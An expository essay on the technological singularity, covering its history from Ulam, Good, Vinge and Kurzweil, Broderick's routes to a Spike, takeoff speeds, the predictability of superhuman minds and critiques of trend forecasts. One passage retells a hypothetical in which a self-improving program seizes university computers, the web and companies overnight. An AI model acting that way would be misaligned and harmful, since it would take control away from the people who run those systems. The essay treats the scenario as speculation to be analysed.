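# The technological singularity and the Spike: whether self-improving intelligence brings a rapid transition, and what it could offer

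## What the singularity hypothesis says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The Australian writer Damien Broderick called it the Spike because a graph of change would stay almost flat for most of human history and then turn almost vertical. In the usual account, artificial intelligence (AI) brings this about. If people ever build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better successor, and the successor can do the same. Researchers call this loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, recursive self-improvement. If the loop runs far enough, it produces superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task.

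For decades nobody could check any of this, because no machine did AI research. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some people have now begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

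The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of the theory of computing who died in February 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. He gives the matter one sentence and doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date. Later writers have credited von Neumann with the word, but it isn't certain whose it was, because Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the remark just before this one but not here.

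The statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines to the idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also outdo humans at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that Good was an eminent academic but his article went largely unappreciated at the time, and that most of the later discussion took place outside universities.

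Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since 1965, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. Superhuman intelligence is an awkward subject for a novelist, who has to write characters cleverer than himself. Vinge tended to avoid this problem. In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), experimenters raise the hero, a chimpanzee, only to human intelligence. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, the characters are in suspended animation when the rest of humanity seems to go through its singularity and vanish.

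Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print, though the Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) dates his introduction of the term to 1982. He presented the widely quoted *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, between 2005 and 2030, and that progress would run much faster once such entities drove it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, he thought, or large networks might, together with their users. People might also join themselves so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's,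 which he read as concerning only normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Broderick's *The Spike* appeared in Australia in 1997 with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*, and in a revised American edition in 2001. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its largest popular audience with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's version differs in emphasis from Vinge's. He bases it on exponential trends that he traces back through the whole history of life. He also expects people to keep up with their machines by merging with them, whereas Vinge feared they might be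 left behind.

### Three claims under one word

By this time the word had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine. One of them, the point when progress is fastest and starts to slow, is close to the opposite of what most people mean. But most of the discussion is about three claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. He gave each a modest version and a strong one.

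The modest version of accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty did. In the strong version, the acceleration also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can use these curves to predict when a given technology will arrive.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Human intelligence has produced all technology so far, so a technology that improves intelligence would create a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

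Vinge's event horizon claim concerns what we can know about the future, not how fast change happens. It holds that minds greater than ours will make a world stranger than we can imagine. In the strong version, the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it does, and no human can think as well as a mind far above the human level.

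The modest versions are compatible, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong ones contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for the same money, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The event horizon thesis rules this out because the forecaster would have to predict what minds smarter than his own will do. The intelligence explosion thesis also rules it out, because once machines do the designing, there is no reason to expect the doublings to keep the pace set by human engineers.

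Some thinkers accept only some of these claims. Chalmers takes the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously and defines the singularity by it, but he gives little weight to curves of hardware progress. In 2010 he thought the bottleneck was finding the right software, and no curve could predict when that would happen. Kurzweil accepts both acceleration and self-improving machines but resists the strong event horizon. In the questions and answers that accompany his book, he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is quite predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He grants that seeing past the singularity is hard, but he attempts it throughout the book. If Vinge read him correctly, von Neumann's version included acceleration and a break in human affairs but not superhuman machines.

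The event horizon could arrive even without acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model of this, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays fixed at a level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows by the same amount every year, so that at time t it is a + bt. Eventually machine intelligence passes X. From then on, the most intelligent minds on Earth are machines, and Vinge's reason for giving up prediction applies in full. The crossing could also come as a surprise, since people notice differences in intelligence near their own level much more readily than differences far below it.

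Evidence for one claim may therefore be no evidence for another. A century of falling computer prices is relevant to acceleration but is weak evidence about whether AI can improve AI. A measured speed-up in AI research would be relevant to the explosion even if the rest of technology had stagnated. Current researchers divide the explosion further by what the machines would have to improve. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to expand chip production as well. The division matters because writing better software can be quick, whereas supplying more compute requires building factories. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas.

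### Why "singularity", and what the curve looks like

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The simplest example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density and no longer describe anything. Vinge borrowed the word because of this breakdown. In 1993 he called the singularity a point where our models must be discarded. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He later softened this in the slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), which describe what lies beyond as less knowable than what came before. The slides also note that some regularity fails at a mathematical singularity, but nothing need become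 infinite there.

Mathematicians call a date at which a growth formula reaches infinity a vertical asymptote. Vinge's singularity does not require one. Kurzweil's growth curve doesn't have one either. It becomes so steep that it looks vertical to an unenhanced human, but its growth rates stay finite. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume an infinity and then dismiss the idea as unphysical. Part of the confusion comes from the black hole metaphor. The word refers to the infinity at a black hole's centre, but Vinge mostly meant something like the event horizon, the finite surface some way out that limits what an outsider can see.

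Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on the kind of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its percentage rate is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil claims that computing follows a milder form of this, which he calls "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. A 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, leads to a more extreme form. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up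 to four years, and by then there have been infinitely many doublings.

The table compares the four cases. Each starts at 1 and stands at 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear: adds 1 every two years | Exponential: doubles every two years | Double exponential: growth rate doubles every two years | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
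| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 billion | no value |

The last column follows the formula 4/(4 − t), which has an asymptote at t = 4. The double exponential outgrows any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date, so faster-than-exponential growth does not by itself imply an asymptote. The first two rows alone are not enough to tell the columns apart.

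The exponential column also has no spike. Its percentage growth rate is constant, and the apparent bend in the curve depends on the scale of the graph. Extending the vertical axis to include larger numbers moves the bend to a later year. For change to turn upward at a particular date, either growth must be faster than exponential or the curve must cross a threshold that matters for some other reason, such as the human level.

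Readers can take the last column seriously without believing in an actual infinity. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process, but adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could go a very long way first. Sandberg likewise treats an asymptote in a model as a sign that some change of regime will occur near that date, after which the model no longer applies.

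The table tracks only speed, which is not the same as intelligence. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. Chalmers also separates the two, defining a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, regardless of how fast it runs.

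The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called hard if it takes days or months and soft if it takes years or decades, though these boundaries have always been loose. In comments added in 2003 to his essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) put a hard takeoff at a few hundred hours and a soft one at decades, perhaps more than a century. Two years later, he called a transition that took years soft. He thought the difference mattered because people could plan and experiment their way through a soft takeoff, while a hard one would hit them like an avalanche.

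## The Spike: Broderick's routes and the limit on prediction

How fast a takeoff runs may depend on what starts it. In "Tearing Toward the Spike", a talk he gave in 2000 and published in 2001, Broderick described four kinds of future in which no Spike arrives and seven routes by which one might. He died in April 2025, according to Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), so he missed most of the events that now make it possible to check his list.

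### Futures without a Spike

The simplest way to miss the Spike is a disaster, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, that ends technical progress before anyone builds a very intelligent machine. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, recalls that Vinge put a plague war into the history behind one of his novels because he needed civilisation to last long enough to support a plot. Even so, the novel's singularity comes shortly after 2210.

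Another possibility is that little changes, or that change is slow enough for people to keep up. The US Air Force assumed something like this in 1996, when it published a study of six possible versions of the year 2025. It had consulted two thousand people over the internet, and the study ran to 3,300 pages. In the version with the most technology, voters took part in electronic referenda, surgeons implanted artificial organs and the economy grew explosively. Broderick thought the study timid because none of the six versions contained a real break with the past. But no Spike had happened by the end of 2025, so the Air Force was right not to predict one for that year.

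AI might also reach roughly human level and stop there. Evolution has produced no cleverer successor to *Homo sapiens* in a hundred thousand years, which could mean that minds like ours are near some ceiling. Vinge described a similar future in 1993, in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves level off, and people end up with very powerful computers that never "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. Chess gives little support to a ceiling at the human level, since programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving. But chess is a narrow skill, and research ability could still have a ceiling.

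Broderick's remaining case is environmental and social collapse, which is slower than ruin by war. In this case, industrial growth uses up resources and damages the environment until the societies that pay for research fall apart. Vinge raised the same danger in a 1995 talk that Broderick describes. Exponential growth often ends in a crash, as when an animal population outgrows its food supply.

### Seven routes that mostly lead to one place

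The table sets Broderick's seven routes beside the four that Vinge gave in 1993.

| Broderick's route | What sets it off | Vinge's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Rising computer power produces a machine of about human ability, which then redesigns itself | Superhumanly intelligent computers |
| Augmented brains | Implants join people to computers, and the pair outthinks any unaided human | Very close links between people and computers |
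| Uploading | Scientists scan a brain in enough detail to run a copy of the mind on a computer | None |
| Networked groups | People, software and the internet combine into something more intelligent than any member | Large networks together with their users |
| Molecular manufacturing | Machines that build things atom by atom make extremely powerful computers cheap | None |
| Biotechnology | Genetics lengthens lives and improves brains | Biological improvement of the human intellect |
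| A deliberate project | A team sets out to write a program that can improve its own code | None |

Vinge was listing ways to create a superhuman mind, which may be why a manufacturing technology isn't among them. He later said that he had never meant to rule out uploading, in an email debate about his ideas published in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He thought uploading had a special advantage because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking that machine minds are impossible. In its simplest form, though, it would produce only human minds that run faster.

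Vinge called the routes that improve people with computers "intelligence amplification", and in 1993 he thought they would very likely be much easier than pure AI. His reason was that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to that mind ought to be easier than understanding it and then building a machine that matches all of it. One of his suggestions was to let human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good player with a program could beat a program on its own. Today the human partner adds very little, so in chess, at least, amplification was a stage on the way to machines that didn't need the human.

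Vinge had changed his ranking by the time of the 1998 debate. A very hard takeoff from large numbers of small programs spread across many machines now came first. The second scenario was that no singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology gradually become a single superorganism.

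Most of Broderick's routes eventually lead to self-improving AI. An uploaded mind is a program, so people can copy it, speed it up and edit it. Anyone who edits it to think better is doing AI research from an unusually good starting point. Augmented brains lead there more gradually. Because the computer improves every year while the biological brain doesn't, the computer does more and more of the thinking.

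In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Bostrom, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that molecular manufacturing would contribute hardware. A machine that could assemble almost anything from atoms would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. Bostrom guessed that methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, run on such computers, might produce superintelligence within a few years. He didn't expect a singularity from manufacturing alone, because people would still have to design everything the assembler made, and complicated machines would take them years to design.

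Biotechnology is the slowest of the routes, because a child born with a better brain still takes about twenty years to become a scientist. In the same collection, Broderick is more interested in what longer lives would do for people. He complains that we spend a quarter of a century-long life learning the basics of being human and lose another quarter, or more, to failing health. Longer-lived researchers might build better AI, but they'd do it through the other routes.

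The wildest account of networked groups came from Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert whom Broderick quotes at length. In his scenario, a student stays up late connecting a program that helps with decisions to a database of software engineering knowledge. As a first test, he successfully uses the program to improve itself. He then uses the better version to improve his operating system and hacking tools. By four in the morning he is taking over the university's computers, by six he is running on the whole web, and by the close of trading he controls several companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Broderick points out that this looks less like a superintelligence than like an ordinary person with a powerful tool. But the loop is the same as in self-improving AI, because each version of the software helps to write the next. Clemmensen defined intelligence, for this purpose, as the ability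 to design and build better computer hardware and software.

Yudkowsky proposed the deliberate project. It differs from the self-improving AI route mainly in that it doesn't have to wait for computer power to rise. Yudkowsky thought software was the bottleneck, and that a well-designed "seed" program could start improving itself on quite modest machines. A program has an advantage over a brain here, since a programmer can print out its code and check every line. In the 1998 discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that with a Manhattan Project behind him and as much computing power as a human brain, he thought he could have a superhuman scientist running within five years, though it might take ten with substantially less power.

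Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason to be confident that the singularity would happen, but the routes aren't independent, which weakens his argument. He noted that three of his four needed better computers. If AI stalls at human level, brain implants and atom-built hardware also become much less able to produce a Spike, since both were supposed to do so by supporting intelligent machines.

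### One steep curve made of smaller ones

Broderick expected one very steep curve of change, but not from any single technology. A technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it approaches its limits. Broderick took from Vinge's 1995 talk the idea that a long trend is made up of many overlapping S-curves. For example, transistors took over when vacuum tubes could get no better.

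Stacked S-curves explain how a trend can outlive any single technology, but they don't by themselves produce a Spike. If each technology makes computing ten times better before it levels off, and a new one takes over every ten years, computing improves tenfold per decade for as long as the replacements keep coming. That is ordinary exponential growth. But if each technology lasts only half as long as the one before, the curve has a vertical asymptote, as in Yudkowsky's example of AI programs that speed up the computers they run on. A Spike therefore needs something to make the replacements arrive faster and faster, which in most of Broderick's routes is a machine that does the designing.

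Nothing guarantees that there will be a next curve. Broderick admitted that extending a trend into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith". On a joke scale of "bogosity", where relativity scored zero and the flat Earth ten, he gave the rise of science towards a Spike a five. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, suspected that people pick the curves in a biased way, paying most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. Forecasters had plotted population until its growth slowed, then moved on to energy use, then space travel, then computer speed, each time forgetting their excitement about the last one.

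Another objection, from the Australian critic Russell Blackford, is that a curve can flatten long before it reaches a physical limit, because society declines to pay for the next step. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, for example. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) lists the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum among the disappointments of the new century, though he suggests that this gloom may be a blip in a curve that is still rising.

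Broderick thought computing would be different because competition puts chipmakers under enormous pressure to make the next processor smaller and faster. They pay for research in many directions at once, so somebody is bound to take the next step if there is one. Vinge argued more broadly that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

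This reply works well for computing but poorly for some of the other routes. A slightly faster chip is worth money as soon as it exists, but half of a molecular assembler or a partly emulated human brain is worth very little unless it has some other use.

### Where the routes stand in 2026

The record since 2001 fits this fairly well. Machine intelligence, which companies could sell at every stage, has advanced much further than anything else on the list. Several of the leading AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code, are openly trying to automate AI research, so Broderick's deliberate project and his self-improving AI have more or less become the same route. Developers train very large neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power, which is not the method Yudkowsky had in mind. Nobody can read such a network line by line as they would a program, and the network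 itself doesn't start with the clear view of its own workings that was supposed to give a seed program its advantage. Bostrom's guess that neural networks would work once the hardware was good enough has held up better.

The internet hasn't woken up, though Clemmensen expected it to by 1 May 2006. Robin Hanson, an economist, called the idea wishful thinking, and Broderick found the date preposterous. But the internet did supply most of the text from which language models learned, a contribution to machine intelligence that neither Vinge's four routes nor Clemmensen's story describes. A programmer who uses an AI agent to improve his own tools is doing roughly what Clemmensen's student did in the first hour of his night.

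Brain implants have become a commercial product, but only for people with paralysis. In March 2026 China approved the first invasive brain implant to reach the market anywhere, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*. The device, called NEO, reads brain signals and uses them to control an air-powered glove, so people who can't move their fingers can pick up a cup and drink. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported in July that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive an implant as an approved commercial product. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has worked with more than thirty participants. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) describes its next trial, which the regulator approved in November, for people with ALS, a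 disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

These devices restore abilities that other people already have. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) summarises the company's published figures. Several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In 1993, Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. The best users have reached about a tenth of the 100 bits per second, and the information mostly travels out of the brain.

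The nearest thing to amplification so far is a prototype tested with one person. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial can use brain signals to give orders to the AI agent Grok, which carries out tasks on a computer. This could matter a great deal to someone who can't speak or type. But anyone with a keyboard can give Grok the same orders, and the extra intelligence comes from the AI. If implants make people superhuman by this route, they'll depend on progress in machine intelligence.

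Uploading has made real progress at its first stage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping how they connect and simulating the result. The mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections another $7–21 billion. By January 2026, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* put the whole job at about $100 million and five years. Much of the saving comes from an AI tool that does the checking. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reported in September that AI also did most of the reconstruction when the Janelia Research Campus and Google mapped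 a male fruit fly's brain, with more than 300 million connections.

A brain map alone doesn't reproduce a mind, however. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a simulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be well before a mouse brain map is likely to be finished, if Asimov Press's five-year estimate is right. The male fly map also led to a craze for videos of simulated flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined how these worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly, for instance, had trained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

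Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes a test of how misleading such demonstrations can be. He and three colleagues connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs and the combination makes no biological sense. The trained network had compensated for the flaws in the brain. This is a serious problem for uploading, because a simulated person who talked just like the original might be a faithful copy or a poor one with a good language model filling the gaps. Asimov Press still thinks it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades.

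Molecular manufacturing has hardly moved towards what Broderick had in mind. Physicists learned to push single atoms into place with the tip of a microscope in 1989, but nobody has turned this into a machine that builds useful objects, let alone one that can build almost anything. Biotechnology has advanced a good deal as medicine. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing in 2023, for inherited blood disorders. But Broderick was hoping for people who could rewrite their own DNA and put off death indefinitely. The longest documented human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

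### What can anyone know about the far side?

Vinge thought that if machine intelligence led to a Spike, we could know almost nothing about what came after it. He came to this view as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge believed that science-fiction writers in general faced the same difficulty, which he called "an opaque wall across the future".

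Superhuman minds would be hard to predict partly because they would have cleverer ideas than ours. Vinge also expected them to share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, whereas many of our concepts assume that minds are separate and stay much the same. He thought even good and evil, as people usually understand them, depended on this assumption and might not fit the new era.

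Broderick put the word "unimaginable" in his subtitle, but he thought some constraints would still hold. In his 1998 contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he says that perhaps none of the lessons of history will offer any guidance after the Spike, except the rules of game theory and the laws of physics. Both exceptions make sense, because a superintelligence needs energy and has to get rid of heat, and game theory describes how agents with different aims affect one another, whatever they are made of. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford adds that nobody after the Spike will travel faster than light. A superintelligence might discover that some of our physics is wrong, but physical laws that have survived a great many tests are still better than no guide, and they rule out many possibilities.

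Others in the collection thought that Vinge's starting premise was wrong. Bostrom pointed out that calling the far side of the singularity unknowable is a strong claim, because it means that no knowledge of it is possible. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what effect their actions would have. Vinge had compared humans to goldfish to suggest how little we would understand of superhuman minds. Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems to have no abstract thought, while humans have abstract thought, language and several sciences of the mind, and groups of people already manage things that no individual understands. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always does.

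In an email discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney argued that even the comparison with insects proves less than it seems. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it treats large animals as possible threats and flies away from them. Some humans do try to catch butterflies, so its behaviour contains a correct prediction about us. We might predict superhuman minds in the same limited way. Vinge also stated his claim more mildly in this discussion, saying that with superhuman intelligence, progress would become qualitatively less understandable than in the past. He agreed that someone whose own mind grew during the change might see only a horizon that moved back as they approached it. He kept the stronger word partly because the same person might not exist after so large a change to see it, just as it seems odd to describe a child as an enhanced embryo.

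*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how we can predict the result of a much better mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. In one example, a weak chess player watches Kasparov play Mr G, an ordinary grandmaster. To guess the next move, he can only look for the best move he can find, so he would make the same guess in the same position for either player. But he can still predict that Kasparov will win, and he'll be wrong if the game ends in a draw. In another example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. You only need to know that your friend wants to get you there, is good at planning and knows the roads.

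Arbital makes the point more precise with a chess example. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and a second program chooses its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against the random program. If the random program makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if Deep Blue makes that move, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. You can therefore become less certain about a sufficiently intelligent opponent's actions and more certain about the result.

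This answers the strong form of Vinge's claim, because we may be able to predict what a mind will achieve even if we can't predict what it will do. But we need to know what the mind is trying to achieve. Bostrom thought we might, because people will create the first superintelligence and, unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to a world that satisfies some value as fully as possible. He admitted that it might still be very hard to calculate what such a world would contain, or to imagine what it would be like to live there. Predictions of this kind are also reliable only if developers can give a machine the values they intend.

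Even if we don't know a superhuman mind's goal, we can still predict something about its means. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. Even if you had no idea what it was for, you could guess that any superconducting cables you saw in it carried power efficiently from one part to another. Most goals need energy and materials, so it's reasonable to expect superhuman minds to collect both, whatever else they do.

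Chess also makes prediction look easier than it would be after a Spike. The rules are fixed, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and in Yudkowsky's example one player is clearly stronger. If two players of Kasparov's strength meet, knowing that both want to win doesn't tell you which one will. In a world of many superintelligences with conflicting goals, knowing what each wanted would likewise not be enough to predict the outcome, and a forecaster would have to fall back on the game theory and physics that Broderick thought might survive.

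## Whether history shows progress speeding up towards a singular date

A forecaster can expect a Spike from a trend alone, without having a view on which of Broderick's routes leads to it or explaining how a machine would improve itself. If change has sped up for as long as anyone can trace it, and the curve keeps its shape, it will turn vertical at a date he can read off a graph. The forecast depends on what he plots and whether the curve is still bending upwards.

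### Kurzweil's milestones

The best-known argument of this kind is Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Kurzweil explains in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) that evolution uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage runs faster than the one before. Evolution produced humans, who produced technology and now use it to make better technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045 and treats the trend as proof that it is inevitable.

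Kurzweil's firmest evidence is the price of computing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that the computer speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year when he wrote. He also claims that the pace of technological progress as a whole doubles every decade. If that continued throughout the twenty-first century, it would produce roughly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

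Progress as a whole has no unit of measurement, unlike the price of computing, which anyone can check. Kurzweil instead uses a list of milestones, such as the first cells, the first humans, farming, printing and the computer. He plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which means the gaps between milestones get shorter.

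But a list can produce this line whatever happened in history. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The wait from each event to the next is then nine-tenths of the time remaining until the present, so the points lie on a perfectly straight line. People tend to choose events in roughly this way because they know and care more about the recent past. A medieval writer who chose events this way would have drawn the same line, ending in his own century. Read literally, the line also implies that milestones become infinitely frequent at the date the list was compiled, not in 2045.

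Kurzweil replied to this objection in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting fifteen lists of events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more, but the slope remains. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't address the bias that all the compilers share because they were looking back from about the same date.

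Kurzweil also plotted a set of milestones assembled by the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of his sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that he once thought he was the first to notice the pattern. Modis's milestones are less precise than they look on a graph, because he generally dated each one by averaging a cluster of events. He complains that Kurzweil neither checks such data carefully nor estimates how uncertain they are.

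*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by Modis, also argues that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The percentage by which a standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below, which is about when anyone would notice, and it can grow only tenfold from there. Modis takes the "knee" in Kurzweil's curve to be this point. But an exponential has no knee, as the table in the first section showed, and the computing that a dollar buys has improved far more than tenfold since Kurzweil's book came out. Modis's argument is stronger for the economy as a whole, where he points out that American output no longer grows exponentially.

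### The equation that ran out in November 2026

People are easier to count than milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group suspected that humans were different because they talk to each other. A larger population can cooperate in more ways, so it may survive better and grow faster.

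They therefore let the growth rate rise with some power of the population, and used 24 historical estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, to find the power. It came out so close to 1 that the growth rate was practically proportional to the number of people. The resulting formula is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, and 66.87 to the power 0.99 is about 64.1, so the formula gives 2.79 billion people. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and the same sum gives 26.6 billion. When t reaches 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. The three authors named the day as Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday, although their margin of error was five and a half years either way.

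| Start of year | Population by the formula | Actual population (approx.) | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |
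| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% | 0.8% |

The date passed last month. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite and was using the idea to get attention. The *Science* article ends by calling for population control.

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and by the early 1970s it had dropped below the rate the formula required. But the population was by then so far ahead of the formula's prediction that it was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. Anyone who checked only the population would therefore have missed the formula's failure for about twenty years.

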